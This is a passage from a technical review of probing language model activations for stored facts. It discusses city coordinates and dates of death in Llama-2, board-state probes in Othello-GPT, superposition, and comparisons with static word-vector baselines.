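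The predictions that are exact for half the towns suggest that the model retained the positions of those towns and nothing about the rest. Equal noise across all the predictions suggests that it retained approximate positions for every town. The region-only probe needs only a label for whether each town is in the north or south.

How much a regional label is worth follows from a standard formula that splits the variation in latitude into two parts:

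Σ(y − ȳ)² = Σ(ȳ_g − ȳ)² + Σ(y − ȳ_g)²

Here y is a town's latitude, ȳ is the average for all towns, ȳ_g is the average for the town's own region, and each sum runs over all the towns. The left side is the total variation. On the right, the variation between regions comes first and the variation within regions second. In the example, 1,600 = 800 + 800. A probe that identifies every region correctly, but nothing finer, scores

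R² = variation between regions / total variation

If countries accounted for 80% of the variation in towns' locations, a probe that recovered only each town's country would score 0.80 with no information about where in the country the town lies.

### Measurements that separate the three

A histogram of the errors distinguishes the half-exact probe from the other two. Its errors are 0 for half the towns and between 4 and 24 degrees for the rest, so a larger sample would show a spike at zero and wide tails. The histogram may not distinguish the region-only probe from the one with random noise. Random noise produces a single hump, and so do the region-only errors if the towns in each region cluster around the region's average.

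The researcher can separate those two by subtracting the regional averages from both the true latitudes and the predictions, then correlating what remains. The region-only predictions don't vary within a region, so they leave nothing to correlate. The correlation is 0.45 for the equal-noise probe and 0.58 for the half-exact one. With many towns, random noise and a well-fitted probe, it would be about 0.58 for both, so this measurement cannot replace the histogram.

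| Probe | Histogram of errors | Correlation within regions |
|---|---|---|
| Half exact | Spike at zero, wide tails | Positive |
| Equal noise | One hump | Positive |
| Region only | Often one hump | None |

The result depends on the choice of groups. If a model has learned which country each town is in but nothing finer, the probe's predictions will correlate with latitude within continents but not within countries. Repeating the test with smaller and smaller groups is therefore worthwhile, as long as each group still contains enough towns.

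A researcher can learn more than either summary shows by checking individual towns across several prompts and several random splits of the data. If the probe is right about the same towns every time, they may be the ones people write about most. If a town's predicted position changes with the prompt, part of the error comes from the wording, and averaging the predictions should raise the score. An error that stays the same suggests that the model's information about the town is inaccurate.

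### A floor and a ceiling for the score

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalises the comparison with regions. The floor is the best R² that some simple information allows, such as the region or the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best R² that the full input allows. Garg then reports how far between them a probe gets:

share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If region is the simple information, the floor is the between-region share from the formula above. All three probes in the example score at this floor, so each recovers a share of zero. That is correct for the region-only probe. The other two contain information about latitude that region does not provide, but they miss some of what region does provide, and the two effects cancel. Garg therefore treats a score at the floor as a failure to show extra information, not as proof that there is none.

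Adding the region to the probe's input, as Hewitt and colleagues proposed for baselines, distinguishes the two cases. With many towns and random noise, it would raise the equal-noise probe's R² from 0.5 to 0.67, while the region-only probe's would stay at 0.5.

The score possible without a language model can be surprisingly high. Garg predicted coordinates for Gurnee and Tegmark's places using only counts of short letter sequences in the place names. R² was 0.61 for places around the world. It was 0.33 for places in New York City, perhaps because many of those names contain a borough or a number. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes of two Llama-2 models had scored 0.22 and 0.36 on the New York places, so we can't tell from these scores whether the probes found a map of the city or clues in the spelling.

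### Othello and the wrong labels

A probe can also score low because its labels describe the right fact in the wrong terms. The best-documented case is the Othello network whose probe scores rose when the labels changed. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves does not directly give the colours on the board.

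Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only tokens were the 60 squares on which players can place a disc, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

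Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, while probes with one hidden layer were almost perfect. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network and changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and which moves are legal depends only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. They therefore labelled each square as empty, "mine" or "yours" from that player's point of view, and linear probes became almost perfect too. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer:

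| Labels and probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white, linear (Li and colleagues) | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Black or white, non-linear (Li and colleagues) | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Black or white, linear (Nanda and colleagues) | not reported separately | 25.0% |
| Black or white, non-linear (Nanda and colleagues) | not reported separately | 1.3% |
| Mine or yours, linear (Nanda and colleagues) | not reported separately | 0.4% |

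All of these probes could also answer "empty", and a probe that always did so would be wrong about 47% of the time. Nanda and colleagues report one linear probe on an untrained network, but its error rate of 63% or more is worse than always answering "empty" and far from the 27% that Li and colleagues found. The earlier figures are therefore the better baseline. By that standard, training improved the linear black-or-white probe by only about six percentage points.

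The change of labels matters because working out a disc's color from its owner requires a multiplication. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s × t is 1 and white when it is −1. An activation may contain both s and t, but a weighted sum cannot multiply them, just as it could not combine hemisphere and month into a season. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication.

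The linear black-or-white probe's failing score of 75% also has a simple explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, and Nanda and colleagues found that from the first layer on, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. A probe that located every disc and guessed its colour at random would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is close to that score. As in the region-only case, the probe gets a coarse distinction right and does no better than chance on the finer one.

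Garg confirmed this with a stricter baseline. It used simple classifiers that received a record of who had last played on each square and how long ago, but no information about flips. With the labels black and white, these classifiers reached 80% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for a linear probe on the network's activations. With the labels mine and yours, the classifiers reached 81% and the linear probe reached 98.6%, so the activations must contain the effects of the flips.

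The result also held up in a separately trained network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports accuracies of about 75% in every layer with the labels "black" and "white", and of 90.8 to 99.5% with "mine" and "yours". The "mine" and "yours" labels worked even in a network with a single layer.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to larger models but did not repeat this comparison. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model, with up to seven billion parameters, on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's, instead of fitting probes for the board. After this alignment, the average similarity between activations for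 random games ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. They interpret this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes gave that the models learn to represent the board.

The measurement doesn't fully support that interpretation. The models in the alignment test had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 24 to 38% of the time. Their activations could be similar because they all record the number of moves so far or the squares already played. The experiment shows that different models process the game in similar ways, but it provides no evidence about which labels make a board linearly readable in larger models.

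### Non-linear storage

In 2022, the natural interpretation of the Othello scores was that the network stored colours non-linearly. The usual test is to compare a more flexible probe's scores on the trained network and an untrained one, and the probe did clearly better on the trained network.

This test cannot distinguish non-linear storage of a fact from linear storage of a related fact, because in both cases a linear probe fails and a non-linear one succeeds. Researchers can tell them apart by looking for labels that a linear probe can predict. Sometimes a change of coordinates is enough. For example, longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, and predicting its sine and cosine instead removes the jump.

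If researchers find no such labels, the fact may be stored non-linearly, or the right labels may not have been found yet. The linear probe's 20% error did not indicate that "mine" and "yours" were the right labels.

### Another layer or another token

The model may also encode the fact at a layer or token position the researcher did not probe. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, could not recover a person's employer from the activations just after the person's name, but recovered it almost every time from those just before the employer's name. To test for this, the researcher can run a sweep, fitting a separate probe for every layer and often for every token position, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* describes.

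A sweep over 32 layers and ten positions produces 320 probes, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. The researcher should therefore choose the layer and position on one set of examples and report the score on another. Garg did this for Othello, choosing the layer on one set of games and scoring the chosen probe once on a different set.

Even probing every layer separately can miss a fact that is spread over several layers, as some of the belief states in Shai and colleagues' transformers were. Training a probe on the concatenated activations of all layers tests for this, but it also gives the probe more weights to fit.

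A layer may also contain a second copy of a fact that a probe has already found. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for this in the fifth layer of Othello-GPT, where linear probes, one for each square, averaged 99.4% accuracy. For each square, the researchers removed from the activations the two directions that its probe used, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probes were 33% accurate, no better than random guessing among three options, so that layer had no second linear copy. The test does not cover other layers or copies that only a non-linear probe could read.

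### Superposition

A model may have to store more facts than an activation has numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small artificial networks can do this by storing each fact along its own direction in the activation, with the directions overlapping. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, which means that a probe for one fact also picks up traces of others.

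Two facts that share a single number show how this affects a score. Let a be 1 if a text mentions a harbour and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for a violin. The network stores only

h = a − b

Suppose each word occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the other. Half the variation in h then comes from the violin, so the best linear probe for the harbour has an R² of exactly 0.5. A non-linear rule that replaces negative values of h with zero reaches 0.99, failing only on the one text in 10,000 that mentions both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a pair of this kind in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that recovery depends on the decoder. As the two facts become rarer, the non-linear rule's score approaches 1, while the linear probe's stays at 0.5.

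The activation length needed to recover many facts depends mainly on how many apply at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, assume that at most k of m possible facts apply to any one text. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the length needed to recover every fact grows roughly with k² for linear probes and roughly with k for the best non-linear methods. Doubling k therefore makes the required length about four times as large for linear probes, but only about twice as large for non-linear methods. These results cover every possible combination of facts, so a probe that only has to work on typical texts may need a shorter activation.

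Real facts also tend to occur together, and interference between related facts can help a probe recover them. Prieto and colleagues found that their networks arranged related words so that *December* contributed to the recovery of *Christmas*. If facts vary together closely enough, a linear probe can recover all of them from fewer numbers than there are facts. However, this makes errors more likely for exceptions to the pattern. If a model stores latitude together with climate, the recovered location of an unusually warm northern town might be too far south.

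A network can also leave some facts out. In the artificial networks of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), activations of intermediate length can hold overlapping directions for some facts and almost nothing for others, even though all the facts are equally important. A probe's average score over all the facts in such a network would look like the half-exact probe's score.

One test for interference is to keep the fact the same and change the rest of the text. If the predicted latitude of Lagos shifts when the prompt also mentions a violin, other information is affecting the probe's output. Averaging over many unrelated contexts should then improve the prediction.

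A more direct test is to replace the linear probe with a method that searches for a small set of directions that add up to the activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tried this on artificial data with 10,000 hidden facts. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, the search scored at least 0.83 when it was given the true directions, while linear probes scored below 0.1 even though they had the true labels. When the researchers instead learned the directions from the data with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for this, many of the directions were badly wrong. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so a failed search there would be hard to interpret.

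### Too few examples

Some middling scores would rise if the researcher had more labelled examples. Suppose that the best possible linear probe for a set of activations has an R² of 0.90. If the activations are normally distributed and the researcher fits d weights to n towns without a penalty, the expected score on new towns is about

R² = 1 − 0.10 × (n − 1) / (n − d − 1)

With 4,096 weights, this gives 0.50 for 5,120 towns, 0.83 for 10,000 and 0.87 for 20,000. A ridge penalty reduces the effect but does not remove it.

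Plotting the held-out score against the number of training examples, similar to the plots Pimentel and Cotterell recommend, can show whether the probe had too few examples. If the curve is still rising when the examples run out, the final score is only a lower bound on what the probe could score with more.

In Othello, the number of examples a probe needs also depends on the labels. Garg fitted probes on about 4,700 positions per square, while Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games. With the smaller set, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 98.6%, close to the 99.6% of the larger experiment. The non-linear probe for "black" and "white" reached 89.2%, compared with 98.7%. The experiments also differed in other ways, but Garg names the smaller training set as a reason to treat these accuracies as lower bounds. The non-linear probe plausibly needs more examples because it has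 to learn a multiplication as well as a direction.

### True labels and the wrong target

A probe's labels normally come from an atlas or a simulator. If a model has learned consistent errors from its training texts, a probe could read the model's information perfectly and still score badly against those labels.

To test whether a probe's apparent errors come from the model's own mistakes, the researcher can ask the model which country each town is in and score the probe against those answers as well. Suppose that the probe's output matches the atlas for 60% of towns and the model's answers for 90%. Most of the apparent errors are then errors in what the model learned. The comparison is most informative for towns where the model's answer differs from the atlas, because the two sets of labels are the same elsewhere.

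In other cases the text does not determine the fact. For example, a set of stories might put a ball in one of two boxes and give clues that always make one box 85% likely. If each box is the likelier one equally often, even an ideal reader's predictions of the ball's actual location would have an R² of only 0.49. The right target would be the probability that the clues support, which is what Shai and colleagues used for their belief states.

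A ceiling, the highest score that the inputs allow, shows such limits. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, which required them to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. When the studies became noisier, a probe's R² for their combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered between floor and ceiling went from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² was not evidence that the transformer represented the quantity less well.

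### When a failed probe is informative

A failed probe shows only that one kind of formula could not predict one set of labels from one set of activations. The linear probes for black and white failed even though the activations contained the state of the whole board. A successful probe shows more, but only that the labels can be predicted from the activations.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points to a case where a probe's success could mislead. Vafa and colleagues studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. It sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Yet Li and colleagues had decoded the board, with an error of 9.4%, from a network trained on championship games. A probe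 can therefore recover most of the board from a network that does not always treat the same board the same way.

A negative result is stronger evidence if the researcher has shown that the probe could have succeeded. One way to show this is to add a small multiple of each town's latitude to the activations along a random direction, refit the probe, and reduce the multiple until the probe no longer detects it. This gives an estimate of the weakest linear signal that the probe would have detected. The second-copy test in Othello-GPT already had such a control, because the same type of probe had reached 99.4% before the researchers removed its directions.

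Other explanations also need to be ruled out. More training examples should no longer improve the probe's score, the sweep should cover every layer and the plausible tokens, and a non-linear probe and alternative labels should do no better. The text must also contain enough information to determine the answer, or the model must have had a chance to learn it. Even then, the result shows a limit on what such probes can read and does not prove that the information is absent.

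The model's own answers can help explain a middling score. If a model can state the latitudes of towns correctly, the information must be available to it somewhere, and the failure mostly reflects the probe's limits. If the model cannot answer either, it is more plausible that the information is absent. Allen-Zhu and Li's results for employers come close to this second case. The same kind of probe had succeeded elsewhere, and the models in which it failed just after the person's name also could not answer most questions about the people they had read about.

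## City coordinates and dates of death: language models against word vectors

The best-documented attempt to read fixed facts from a language model dates from 2023, when Gurnee and Tegmark set out to extract "an actual map of the world" from Meta's Llama-2 models. They compiled six lists of names with known positions in space or time, ran each name through the models and fitted a ridge regression to the activation at its last token. The table gives R² for held-out names, at a layer 60% of the way through each model:

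| List | Names | What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
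| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes' scores rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes scored higher on larger models than on smaller ones, and higher on Llama-2 than on Pythia, probably because Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Probes with a hidden layer were at best slightly more accurate than linear ones.

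The world list contains only places whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views in three years, so it leaves out most villages. About a quarter of its names came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed such names to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation of the word *Iowa* itself. The model still has *Iowa* in its input when it processes the last token.

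They also varied the text in front of the name. A question about latitude and longitude made almost no difference, so the model seems to compute what the probe reads without being prompted. Ten random tokens lowered the scores more than they had expected, and capital letters lowered them somewhat.

### An earlier result and the effect of size

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) called the geographic knowledge of language models "limited". They probed five small models for the positions of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, using sentences such as "She moved to X". They scored each probe by the percentage by which its average error in kilometres was lower than that of a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates.

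A linear probe on Word2Vec vectors cut the error by 50%. Of the language models, only the large version of BERT did better, at 56%. With a more flexible probe, Word2Vec did best. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, which is good enough to identify the continent but little more. Word2Vec had the advantage of being trained on at least 100 billion words of news, about 30 times as much text as BERT.

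Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the models were too small. The largest had 345 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than Llama-2-70B (their paper says 500 times). Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) support this reply in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. They probed about ten model families for the same world places, and R² rose steadily with model size. Even tiny models produced a recognisable map.

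Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to use. Godey and colleagues tested for this effect by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which made the scores slightly worse. This is a weak control because the copy adds no new information. Ridge regression on the doubled activations is equivalent to ridge regression on the originals with half the penalty.

The reply about size also does not explain Word2Vec's good result. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own lists. Gupta and colleagues used more than 1,600 cities and found a strong correlation between predicted and real distances, but Gurnee and Tegmark describe earlier studies of word statistics, including this one, as limited to a few hundred well-known cities and fairly weak correlations.

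### Country labels that resemble a map

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe how a probe could draw a map that the model does not have. Suppose the model has learned only which country each place is in, and its activations contain one number that is 1 for places in Norway and 0 elsewhere, another that is 1 for places in Egypt and 0 elsewhere, and so on. A probe can give the first number a weight of 65 and the second a weight of 27, roughly the central latitudes of the two countries, and so put every place at the centre of its country. The result looks like a map, but the positions of the countries come from the labels the researchers supplied.

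To test this, they fitted probes without any examples from one country and then applied them to that country. For each place, the "proximity error" is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error was 0.07 when the probe had been fitted on other places in the country and 0.16 when it had not. Holding out a borough of New York City raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from chance. Holding out a century hardly changed it, from 0.115 to 0.119.

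When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the predictions for its places tended to lie in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned positions and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They grant that labels for regions that cross borders could produce the same result. For instance, a label for the Iberian peninsula would put Portuguese towns near Spanish ones even if the probe was trained on no examples from Portugal.

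In another test, they trained the probe without one type of place, such as natural landmarks. For the largest model, the proximity error rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, so the probe mostly relied on features that different types of place share.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, objected that correlation with location is not the same as a map. He noted that earlier studies had found geography in text, and that the published map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic. His colleague Ernest Davis added that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees rather than a circle, and bet that the model does not use these positions to calculate distances.

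Marcus is right about the earlier studies. The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence, since a probe that minimises squared error will put a place between America and Europe if its activation fits both. The break in longitude comes from the researchers' labels. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) fitted probes using distances on a globe, which has no such break, and the countries on their maps became easier to tell apart. Probe scores can't settle Davis's bet, which is about whether the model uses the positions.

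### The same names in static word vectors

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that more work is needed to show that the model in Gurnee and Tegmark's study has *learned* a world model, because word statistics already contain some geography. Comparing the model's activations with word vectors for the same names is a step toward showing this.

Barenholtz made this comparison for two of the six lists, the world places and the historical figures, using Gurnee and Tegmark's split into training and test names. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and fitted a ridge regression to the averages. On the test names that each collection covers, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The highest scores came from fastText, whose method also uses parts of words.

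To compare them with language models, Barenholtz scored everything on the same 6,690 places and 7,316 people:

| What the probe reads | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, averaged | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings, averaged | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

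Barenholtz chose the best Llama-2 layer using only training names. Llama-2's advantage over GloVe was between 0.28 and 0.41, and it stayed clearly above zero when Barenholtz resampled whole countries or centuries.

Most of the advantage over static vectors must come from how the layers process the name. Activation length explains little of it, since R² fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 when Barenholtz compressed Llama-2's 4,096 numbers to 300, the length of the static vectors. This is a better control than doubling the activations. Combining a name's tokens does not explain the advantage alone, because the averaged input embeddings include all of the tokens and do no better than static vectors.

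More training text could still explain part of the gap, as Llama-2 trained on about 20 times as much text as Word2Vec. Spelling could also explain part of it, since Garg's letter-sequence counts, which use no word meanings, reached 0.61 on the world places, slightly more than the averaged word vectors.

The result also depends on the list of places. In an earlier version of the study, with about 100 cities from around the world, probes on word vectors scored between 0.66 and 0.87 for latitude and longitude. The same probes recovered almost nothing about elevation and did worse than a constant guess for population and wealth per head. With only about 20 test cities, these numbers are imprecise, but they suggest that word vectors do much better on well-known cities than on a long list that includes railway stations and lakes.

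Barenholtz applied the same control to decoded emotions and pain. Averaged word vectors again recovered much, but not all, of what researchers had found in language models.

### Vectors for identified places and people

Some of the averaged vectors describe the wrong thing. Godey and colleagues mention Fully, a town in Switzerland whose static vector would mostly reflect the English adverb. Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns vectors from Wikipedia, avoids this problem by giving each article's subject a vector of its own in addition to the vectors for ordinary words. Barenholtz used these entity vectors for the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have one:

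| What the probe reads | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

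For year of death, the entity vectors scored higher than Pythia and 0.01 to 0.02 lower than Llama-2, a difference too small to be reliable. For places, they matched Pythia but scored about 0.11 lower than Llama-2. Much of what a probe finds in these models can therefore also be recovered from a fixed list of associations, provided the list belongs to the right entity.

Pythia and the entity vectors have about the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error in kilometres is only half as large. Since R² depends on squared errors, Pythia's predictions must be much closer for most places and very far off for some. Some of the large errors may come from confusion between places with similar names, which cannot happen with entity vectors. Llama-2's median error is smaller still, at 758 kilometres.

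The entity vectors arguably have an easier task than Llama-2. Barenholtz supplies the correct entity, while Llama-2 has to identify the place or person from the name alone. The lists also come from Wikipedia, where an article about a town usually begins with its country and region. Barenholtz accepts both points and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof, not a fair comparison.

The comparison also covers only the 89% of places and 63% of people with an entity vector. Every method does worse on the rest. Llama-2's R² for latitude, for example, falls from 0.89 to 0.70.

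### Sorting by country and century

Places on the world list differ in location mainly because they are in different countries. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than the 0.91 for Llama-2-70B, although this prediction uses no information about where in a country a place lies. For historical figures, predicting the date of death from the true century alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

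A high R² on these lists therefore mostly reflects getting the country or century right. Barenholtz tested for finer information by measuring correlations within countries and within centuries. Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude within countries, and at 0.12 for dates of death within centuries. The corresponding figures for GloVe were 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05. Barenholtz concludes that language models' advantage is mostly in coarse sorting, where word associations are also strong, and is smallest where a map or timeline should help most.

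But a noisy map would also have trouble within countries, because the same error matters more over a short distance. One can calculate how much trouble to expect. Let w be the share of the variation that lies within groups, which is 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death. If a well-fitted probe makes random errors of the same typical size everywhere, the expected correlation within groups is

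r = √(R² × w / (R² × w + 1 − R²))

where R² is the probe's overall score. The table compares this with Barenholtz's measurements:

| | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, measured | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GloVe, expected from a noisy map or timeline | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B, measured | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
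| Pythia-2.8B, expected | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, measured | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, expected | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

For dates, the two agree almost exactly. A probe with a median error close to a century can hardly put people from the same century in order, even if it reads a perfectly smooth timeline. So the low correlations within centuries are not evidence that the model stores century labels instead of dates.

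For places, every measured correlation is lower than expected. The probes' outputs contain more information about which country a place is in than a map with evenly spread errors would, which supports Barenholtz's interpretation. The calculation is rough because real errors are probably larger for obscure places, and the correlations mainly reflect countries with many places on the list.

Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the item's true country or century. This raised Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.94 for year of death. Averaging cancels random errors, so R² could rise even if the predicted differences within groups contained real information. Under the same assumptions as before, the R² of a noisy map or timeline would rise to about 0.95, so this test cannot tell the two explanations apart.

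The information about countries extends beyond country names. Barenholtz removed from the GloVe vectors the 20 directions that best describe a set of 68 country names. R² for latitude fell from 0.47 to about 0.38, a drop of 0.095, compared with 0.032 for similar sets of random words. Most of the signal remained, much as the circle of months remained when Karkada and colleagues removed the direct links between months.

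### Removing the country from the activations

If Llama-2 stores only country labels, removing them should leave no information about location. Barenholtz tested this by fitting a formula that predicts each activation from the place's country, then subtracting the prediction. This removed at most about a quarter of the variation in the activations, but the R² of a new probe for latitude and longitude fell to 0.01 or below.

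This large fall is weak evidence about how the model stores locations. Country accounts for 96% of the variation in latitude, so even an activation that contained every place's exact latitude would allow an R² of only 0.04 after the removal.

The correlations within countries are more informative. Without the country information, the new probe's correlations for Llama-2 were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, clearly higher than the original probe's 0.35 and 0.23. The original probe was fitted to reduce the total error, nearly all of which depended on telling countries apart. Presumably its weights helped with that even where they put places within a country in the wrong order. Once a probe no longer had to separate countries, it could use the activations to locate places within them.

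Llama-2's activations therefore contain more information about locations within countries than the standard probe recovers. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variation in latitude within countries. Country labels alone cannot explain this, but labels for states and provinces could, and about a quarter of the names on the list originally included a state or province.

Barenholtz then asked how much of this finer information the static vectors share. Removing everything that GloVe could predict linearly, beyond the country, lowered Llama-2's within-country correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of the ordering within countries therefore remained after the part GloVe could predict was removed. For people who died in the same century, the weak correlation of 0.13 fell to 0.03.

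A similar test without the first step measured the overall overlap between Llama-2's activations and the static vectors. The static vectors can predict at most a third of the variation in the activations. Removing that predictable part lowered R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing random directions of equal size made almost no difference. Adding the static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the vectors contain almost nothing about location or date that a linear probe cannot already find in Llama-2's activations.

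### Continents and periods that the probe has not seen

Places from one missing country still have neighbours among a probe's examples, so Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test with whole continents. Each of five continents was missing in turn, and so was each of five periods of history. The table gives R² over all the predictions for the missing groups:

| What the probe reads | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
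|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entities | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

Every score for places is below zero, so the predictions were worse than always giving the average position. Llama-2's median error for the longitude of places in the Americas was about 153 degrees, almost halfway around the world. When the Americas were left out of training, nearly all the training examples lay east of the Atlantic, so the probe had to extrapolate to a part of the world missing from its training data.

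If the activations contained one dominant direction along which longitude increased steadily, a probe could learn it from four continents and apply it to the fifth. The negative scores are good evidence against such a simple map, but weaker evidence against other kinds, because a model with an accurate but curved map could produce the same scores. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, for example, word vectors represent positions as waves, and a weighted sum of waves that fits one half of the world may fit the other half badly. The probe may also have relied on languages or climates that vary with longitude on the four continents but not on the fifth.

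The better scores for countries left out of training are compatible with this. Without Portugal, a probe can still learn from Spain and Morocco, so it only has to fill a gap. It could do that if the activations encoded either region labels or a map.

Dates of death are the only part of this test where language models succeeded and static vectors failed, though an R² of 0.19 is low. Llama-2's median errors were largest at the two ends of the timeline, 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. For the three periods in between, they were 97 to 133 years. These smaller errors are less impressive than they sound, because each of those periods is only about 200 years long. Guessing 1492 for everyone who died between 1386 and 1599 would never be off by more than 107 years.

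### Larger and newer models

The largest language model in Barenholtz's comparison was Llama-2-7B, and Barenholtz notes that much larger models may contain more than coarse sorting. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a larger model.

In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, R² rose by only 0.03 for world places from the smallest to the largest Llama-2 model, but by 0.14 for places in New York City, where no country label can help. Larger models may therefore add mainly fine detail. But the largest model's score for New York City, 0.36, was hardly better than the 0.33 that Garg obtained from spelling.

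Godey and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were more accurate on every continent, but that their errors were more unequal between countries. Pythia-1B did poorly in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors tended to be smaller for countries mentioned often in Pythia's training text, though the correlation was mild, and a place's population made no difference.

*GPSBench* (2026) tested how well 14 models, most of them from 2025, could match coordinates to places when answering in words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 96.5% for the country, 72.9% for the province and 23.0% for the city. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. These results resemble the coarse sorting in the probe experiments, but they fit a noisy map equally well, because an error of 100 kilometres usually leaves the country right and the city wrong.

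A stronger test would keep whole groups of places out of the language model's training as well as the probe's. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, did something similar within cities. They trained three recent open models (9 to 20 billion parameters) to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from the text of Airbnb listings, and withheld the listings for some areas.

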